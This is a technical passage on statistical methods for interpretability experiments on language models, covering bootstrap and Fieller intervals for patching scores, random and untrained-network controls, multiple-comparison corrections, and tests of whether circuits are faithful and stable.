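In the invented example, the average of the two models' scores is 0.025. If the claim concerns only A and B, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.04 to 0.09. If A and B are a sample from a wider population of models, the calculation has two data points, 0.12 and −0.07. Their standard error is 0.095, and with two observations the interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, from about −1.18 to 1.23. Testing many more prompts per model would hardly change this wider interval.

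Adding models narrows the interval quickly at first. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.134, as in this example, five independent models would give an interval of about ±0.17, and 36 would give ±0.05. But models from one family aren't independent, because they share much of their design and often their training data. At the extreme, if models in the same family behaved identically, five models from three families would count as three, and the interval would be ±0.33.

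The same limit applies when every model agrees. If an effect appears in all five of five independently drawn models, up to 45% of the population could still lack it at 95% confidence. With three models, the figure is 63%. The five models in which Li and colleagues found the depth pattern came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so they provide less evidence than five independent models would. Researchers also choose models with public weights that fit their hardware, rather than drawing them at random, and these may differ from larger or newer models in ways that confidence intervals don't account for.

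Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, came closer to sampling models, using up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested two techniques based on activation patching. Both compress examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, into a list of numbers, which researchers insert into a run without examples. Function vectors use the average outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors use the activations after a whole layer. If the technique works, the model performs the task about as well as if it had seen the examples.

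The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which the inserted vector reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

| Fraction of accuracy reached | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The default settings caused many of the failures. The original work on function vectors found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. For naming capital cities, Mistral-v0.3 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect, and results kept improving up to 512. A near-zero result with ten heads would have shown only that ten were too few. The best layer for inserting the vector also varied widely between models and tasks. However, the figures for the best settings are somewhat too high, because Da Silva and colleagues took the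 maximum over many settings with only 50 test words per task.

The sign of a comparison could depend on the technique. Models trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for explanations in the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and other architectural features, but found no clear pattern apart from unusual behaviour in Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly on a larger model's predictions.

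They also tested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by comparing predictions from a model's later layers with those from its earlier ones. It doesn't involve patching, but it shows that results from one model family may not hold for others, however many sizes of that family are tested. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama models. In the new tests, it raised the accuracy of Llama 7B on a set of questions about common misconceptions from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Llama 2 70B.

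One model with a clearly negative score is enough to refute the claim that a component helps in every model, provided the experiment was valid in that model. But a claim about most models, or about the effect of size, needs several independent models of each kind. Chen and colleagues' results from two Pythia models can show that the larger one responded differently to the patch, but not that its size was the reason.

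## Reporting uncertainty: intervals, controls and sensitivity checks

Readers can check a claim about one model or many only if the paper reports more than the score. Most of the numbers they need come from runs already in the experiment. Controls and repeated searches take more compute, but they reveal mistakes that no summary of the scores can.

### What a results table should contain

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
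|---|---|
| Average clean, corrupted and patched values | Taking a large score for a large effect when the gap is small |
| Number of prompts and of sentence templates | Counting variants of one sentence as independent evidence |
| Accuracy on the task | Explaining a behaviour that the model rarely shows |
| Distribution of gaps, including how many are near or below zero | Trusting an average that a few prompts determine |
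| Formula, direction of patching and sign convention | Reading 0 as "no effect" when it means that the behaviour is gone |
| Order of averaging and dividing | Comparing a ratio of means with a mean of ratios |
| Whether "±" gives a standard deviation or a standard error | Confusing spread with uncertainty |

Including these items only adds length, and leaving one out can reverse a reader's conclusion. In the invented comparison of two models, for example, Model A's result would appear as "0.12 ± 0.45" if the report didn't say what the ± value meant. A reader who mistook 0.45, the standard deviation, for the standard error would wrongly conclude that the score is indistinguishable from zero.

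Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend calculating several metrics for every patch and looking at the right and wrong answers separately. Suppose that in the corrupted run, the right answer, "Mary", has a log-probability of −3.5 and the wrong answer, "John", has −0.7, a difference of −2.8. A patch that only damages the model might lower "Mary" to −3.8 and "John" to −2.5. The difference rises to −1.3, which gives a score of 0.25 if the clean and corrupted differences are 6 apart, even though "Mary" has become less likely. Looking at the separate values shows this and takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced them.

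### Bootstrapping a ratio of means

The bootstrap gives an interval for a ratio of means in five steps.

1. Draw prompt pairs at random with replacement, as many as the data set contains. If several pairs share a sentence template, draw whole templates and take all the pairs from each.
2. Average the numerators and the gaps separately over the pairs drawn.
3. Divide the average numerator by the average gap.
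4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of a 95% interval.

The model doesn't have to run again, because the saved clean, corrupted and patched values are enough.

For the five pairs in the earlier example, whose ratio of means was 0.61, this procedure gives an interval of 0.50 to 1.36. The delta-method standard error would give 0.38 to 0.84. The bootstrap interval is wider and reaches higher because some draws contain mostly pairs with tiny gaps. About 1% of draws contain only the two pairs with gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, and their results range from −25 to 25. The percentile interval excludes these extremes, so a paper should also report in how many draws the average gap was near or below zero.

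Recomputing the average gap in every draw is important. In the five-pair example, keeping it fixed at 1.8 would raise the approximate standard error from 0.12 to 0.16, because this doesn't account for larger numerators going with larger gaps. In other data, the same shortcut could make the standard error too small.

Drawing whole templates matters because prompts from the same template tend to score similarly. Suppose 200 prompts come from 10 templates of 20 prompts each, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the mean score is then √(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7 times what it would be if the prompts were independent. The 200 prompts estimate the mean about as precisely as 69 independent ones would.

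*ARC-STAR* (2026), a study of models that simulate physical systems, found a similar difference in practice. Its intervals were about 1.7 times as wide when it resampled four simulated trajectories instead of eight separate runs. Even the wider intervals are rough, because resampling four trajectories allows only 35 different combinations.

### What recent papers resample

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports intervals for a ratio of means based on patching. *PRISM* (2026) reports them for the effects of activation interventions on models that use software tools. *SameFact* (2026) compares models' responses to the same safety facts in different settings, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studies fine-tuning. Both concern other kinds of experiment, but their procedures would also work for patching.

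| Paper | What it resamples | Number of draws | Additional precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* | Prompts | 2,000 | Checks that the average denominator is positive in every draw |
| *PRISM* | 19 families of scenarios | 10,000 | Widens the intervals to allow for multiple comparisons |
| *SameFact* | Matched pairs, then 43 template families | 100,000 | Repeats the analysis without each family in turn |
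| *Don't Inoculate Everything* | Training seeds and test questions | 5,000 or 20,000 | Recomputes both reference scores in every draw |

*PRISM* has 800 responses in each main condition, but they come from 40 scenarios, in several languages and with several random seeds. Resampling the 800 responses separately would treat translations of one scenario as new evidence. Drawing 10,000 resamples makes the calculation more precise but doesn't add scenarios.

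*Don't Inoculate Everything* also sets normalised scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Doing this when reporting patching results would be a mistake, because it would hide suppression and overshooting.

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the resampling reproduces. When Li and colleagues resampled text sequences, the apparent depth effect in Qwen2.5-7B had a narrow interval of 0.021 to 0.029, even though whitespace caused the effect.

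### Fieller's interval

Fieller's interval, named after the statistician E. C. Fieller, handles an uncertain denominator without dividing by it. If the true ratio of means is $R$, then $y - Rg$ has a true average of zero. For each possible value of $R$, the researcher calculates the observed average of $y - Rg$ and its standard error. The interval contains every value of $R$ for which that average is close enough to zero:

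$$(\bar y - R\bar g)^2 \le \frac{t^2}{N}\left(s_y^2 - 2R\,s_{yg} + R^2 s_g^2\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the delta-method variance with the candidate $R$ in place of the estimate. The multiplier $t$ is about 1.96 for a 95% interval in a large sample and 2.78 for five pairs.

With the original five pairs, the interval contains every value below −0.71 and every value above 0.46, so it has no upper or lower limit. With 50 pairs that have the same averages, variances and covariance, the interval is 0.55 to 0.71.

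This happens because the average gap is 1.8 with a standard error of 0.80, which puts it 2.25 standard errors from zero, short of the required 2.78. The true average gap could therefore be zero or slightly negative. If it is close to zero, the true ratio could be very large, and its sign would depend on the sign of the gap. When the numerator could also be zero, the interval can contain every possible value.

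A patch can have a measurable effect even when the interval for its score is unbounded. In the example, the average change in the logit difference is 1.1, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 1.91. The patch clearly raises the logit difference, but five pairs are too few to say what fraction of the gap it restores. The researcher can report the effect in logits and leave out the score.

The percentile bootstrap gives finite limits for the same data, which makes the problem easy to miss. Fieller's interval takes almost no extra computing, but it assumes the two averages are roughly normally distributed. If prompts share templates, the variances also have to be calculated from template totals rather than single prompts.

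### Filtering small gaps

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) removed pairs with small denominators in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B sequences of random 0s and 1s and measured its predictions for the next symbol. The sequences in each pair had different statistics, such as the number of 1s. They generated 256 pairs and kept 229 after a filter that they describe only as removing small denominators.

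Filtering out pairs with small gaps makes the average score much more stable, but the average then covers only pairs that the model clearly distinguishes, about 89% of the original set. In the excluded pairs, the model's predictions hardly differ between the two sequences.

Excluding the 27 pairs could change the result a lot if it is a mean of ratios. In one condition, the 229 remaining pairs had a score of 0.88. If the excluded pairs averaged 0, the mean over all 256 would be 0.79. If they averaged −5, which is possible with tiny denominators, the mean would be 0.26. A ratio of means would hardly change, because pairs with small gaps have little weight in it.

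A researcher who chooses the cut-off after seeing the scores can try several and keep the one that gives the clearest result. The clean and corrupted runs determine every gap, so the researcher can avoid this by fixing the rule before patching anything. The researcher should then report the cut-off, the result with and without the filter, and the excluded pairs' effects in logits, and state whether the rule removes only small gaps or large negative ones as well.

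### Random components and untrained networks

A score can differ reliably from zero and still be no larger than an arbitrary patch would produce. Chlon and colleagues tested for this by patching only four directions in the model's activations, chosen on separate prompts. They compared the result with that of patching four random directions, adjusted so that the patch was equally large. The table gives the scores with 95% bootstrap intervals for sequences of 0s and 1s and for another task they call keybinding.

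| Task and layer | Chosen directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Keybinding, layer 24 | 0.254 (0.237 to 0.270) | 0.008 (0.006 to 0.011) |
| Keybinding, layer 26 | 0.338 (0.315 to 0.361) | 0.015 (0.011 to 0.018) |
| 0s and 1s, layer 24 | 0.880 (0.814 to 0.946) | −0.047 (−0.090 to −0.005) |
| 0s and 1s, layer 26 | 0.854 (0.799 to 0.910) | −0.051 (−0.105 to 0.003) |

Three of the four intervals for random directions exclude zero, so excluding zero is not enough to show that a direction has a special role. The chosen directions also pass a stricter test, which is to score far higher than the random ones. A score of 0.01 would have failed that test, even with a very narrow interval.

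Other heads in the same layer are suitable controls for a single attention head because patching them changes the model at the same depth, though the researcher should also compare the sizes of the changes. Several controls are better than one, since an interval for one randomly chosen head shows how its effect varies between prompts but not how much the effect varies between randomly chosen heads.

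Untrained networks provide another control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study that ran many statistical tests without correction and found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper shows a similar failure in a language model with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some of the model's activations had "significant" correlations with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but other results are well above chance and still no better than what the same method finds in an untrained network.

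Copying the entire residual stream at the final token after the last layer always reproduces the clean output, so the score is 1 even in an untrained model. The scores of whole-layer patches may therefore rise towards the end of the model because of its architecture rather than anything it learned. Running the same sweep on an untrained copy shows how much of the rise the architecture explains. The comparison should include effects in logits, since the gap between clean and corrupted outputs is often tiny in an untrained model.

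Besides randomising the whole model, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use an earlier training checkpoint. Each choice tests a different explanation. For example, an effect that already exists at an early checkpoint can't depend on what the model learned later.

Such controls often take little compute, and about 20 random versions can be enough for one test. If the real effect is larger than all $B$ random ones, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for $B = 20$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, because that work is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them.

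### Correcting for many patched sites

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and testing each at the 5% level would give about seven false positives even if no head mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. An effect then has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero for 144 heads, instead of 1.96, and about 4.8 for the model's 32,491 edges. With these higher thresholds, the experiment will miss more weak but real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings instead of the chance of having any.

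*PRISM* applies the Bonferroni correction to its intervals. For a group of 18 comparisons, it uses 99.7% intervals, which are about 1.5 times as wide as 95% intervals if the results are normally distributed. Such intervals need many bootstrap draws, because only about 14 of the 10,000 draws lie beyond each limit.

The correction also increases the number of random controls needed. Twenty random versions are enough for one head, but a Bonferroni-corrected test of 144 heads needs almost 2,900. An alternative is to record the largest effect in any head for each random version and compare every real head with those maxima. Twenty versions are then enough for the whole sweep, provided that effects in different heads are on a comparable scale.

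Picking the best head from a sweep also exaggerates its score. If all 144 heads had a true score of zero and a standard error of 0.05, the highest observed score would typically be about 0.13. Measuring the selected head again on new prompts removes this bias and requires patching only one site. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for candidate components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit. They suggest using similar prompts to narrow down what a component does and a much wider range to confirm the circuit.

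### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests set strict standards:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
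- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges added at random.

Of the six circuits tested, the two that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit hardly changed the faithfulness of either.

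A more lenient test compares a circuit with 100 random ones. To show at the 5% level that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits, it must beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the full model. Together, the two results show that these circuits are far better than random selections but aren't complete or minimal explanations.

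The comparison with random circuits can also depend on the baseline. When Shi and colleagues used token replacement, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so a control needs the same baseline checks as the original score.

Their equivalence test also has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. A circuit passes unless the data prove that it differs from the model, so a small experiment makes passing easier. The test allows the circuit to win on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that wins on 14 out of 20 passes because the result is compatible with a true rate of 60%, but one that wins on 140 out of 200 fails, although the proportion is the same. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test misses real differences.

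The test also does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 logits too low on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.01 logits too high would fail.

### Testing a claim of no effect

A claim that a component has no effect needs a test in which the researcher has to prove that the effect is small. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest average score that would matter, for example 0.10 in either direction. The claim passes at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately at 5%.)

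| Mean score | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.06 | Any average effect is smaller than 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.14 | Undecided |

An ordinary test would call both results "not significant", but only the first is evidence of a negligible average effect.

This test requires a larger sample. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the researcher needs about 700 independent prompts to give a component whose true average is exactly zero a 90% chance of passing. The researcher also has to justify the limit, and a study of single heads may need a stricter one and many more prompts.

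### A threshold for circuit stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap data sets and reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. They also recommend reporting how the circuit's error varies, justifying the search settings, and repeating the search with different settings and baselines. Repeating the search makes this one of the more compute-intensive checks, but it can reveal when a circuit depends on a few particular prompts.

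The threshold would be hard to exceed in practice. Of the eight model–task combinations in the earlier table, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small exceeds it, with a single-edge circuit.

A single threshold is unlikely to suit every task, because the index depends on circuit size. Two 7-edge circuits that differ by one swapped edge fall below the threshold, but two 500-edge circuits can differ by 50 swapped edges and still reach 0.82. Very large circuits can pass by chance, since two random selections of 90% of a model's edges have an expected index of about 0.82.

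The index also gives every edge the same weight, as Méloux and colleagues point out. A circuit whose strongest edges appear in every search may fail because weak edges keep changing. Reporting how often each edge appears would show this and requires no further searches.

A stable circuit can still reproduce the model badly, so the report should include the circuit's error on prompts that the search didn't use. Méloux and colleagues suggest summarising the variation in this error by dividing its standard deviation by its mean, but that ratio can mislead. A circuit whose error averages 1% with a standard deviation of 1% has a ratio of 1, while one whose error averages 70% with a standard deviation of 5% has a ratio of 0.07. The second circuit looks steadier by this measure, although it is wrong most of the time.

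The 0.8 figure is therefore more useful as a warning than as a pass mark. It is better to compare a circuit's overlap with the overlap expected by chance at the same size, and to score the resampled circuits on one common set of prompts. If all the scores are high but the edges differ, the circuits may be interchangeable, and the paper should report all of them instead of choosing one.

### A model report

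The following invented report describes one head in a model with 12 heads per layer.

> Head 8.3 was the strongest of 144 heads in a sweep on separate prompts. On 200 new IOI pairs (10 templates, 20 pairs each), the model preferred the right name in 97% of clean runs. Copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run raised the average logit difference from −2.60 to −2.00, compared with 3.40 in the clean run. The right name's logit rose by 0.50 and the wrong name's fell by 0.10. The score is 0.10, which is the average change from patching (patched − corrupted) divided by the average gap (clean − corrupted). Its 95% interval is 0.06 to 0.14, from 10,000 bootstrap draws of whole templates, and the average gap was positive in every draw. The middle 80% of gaps lie between 2.1 and 9.4. Excluding the three gaps below 0.5, a cut-off fixed before patching, leaves the score at 0.10. When each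 pair is scored separately, the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The other 11 heads in the layer score between −0.02 and 0.03. With a third name in the corrupted prompt, head 8.3 scores 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11). These results support a small positive effect in this model on sentences of this kind.
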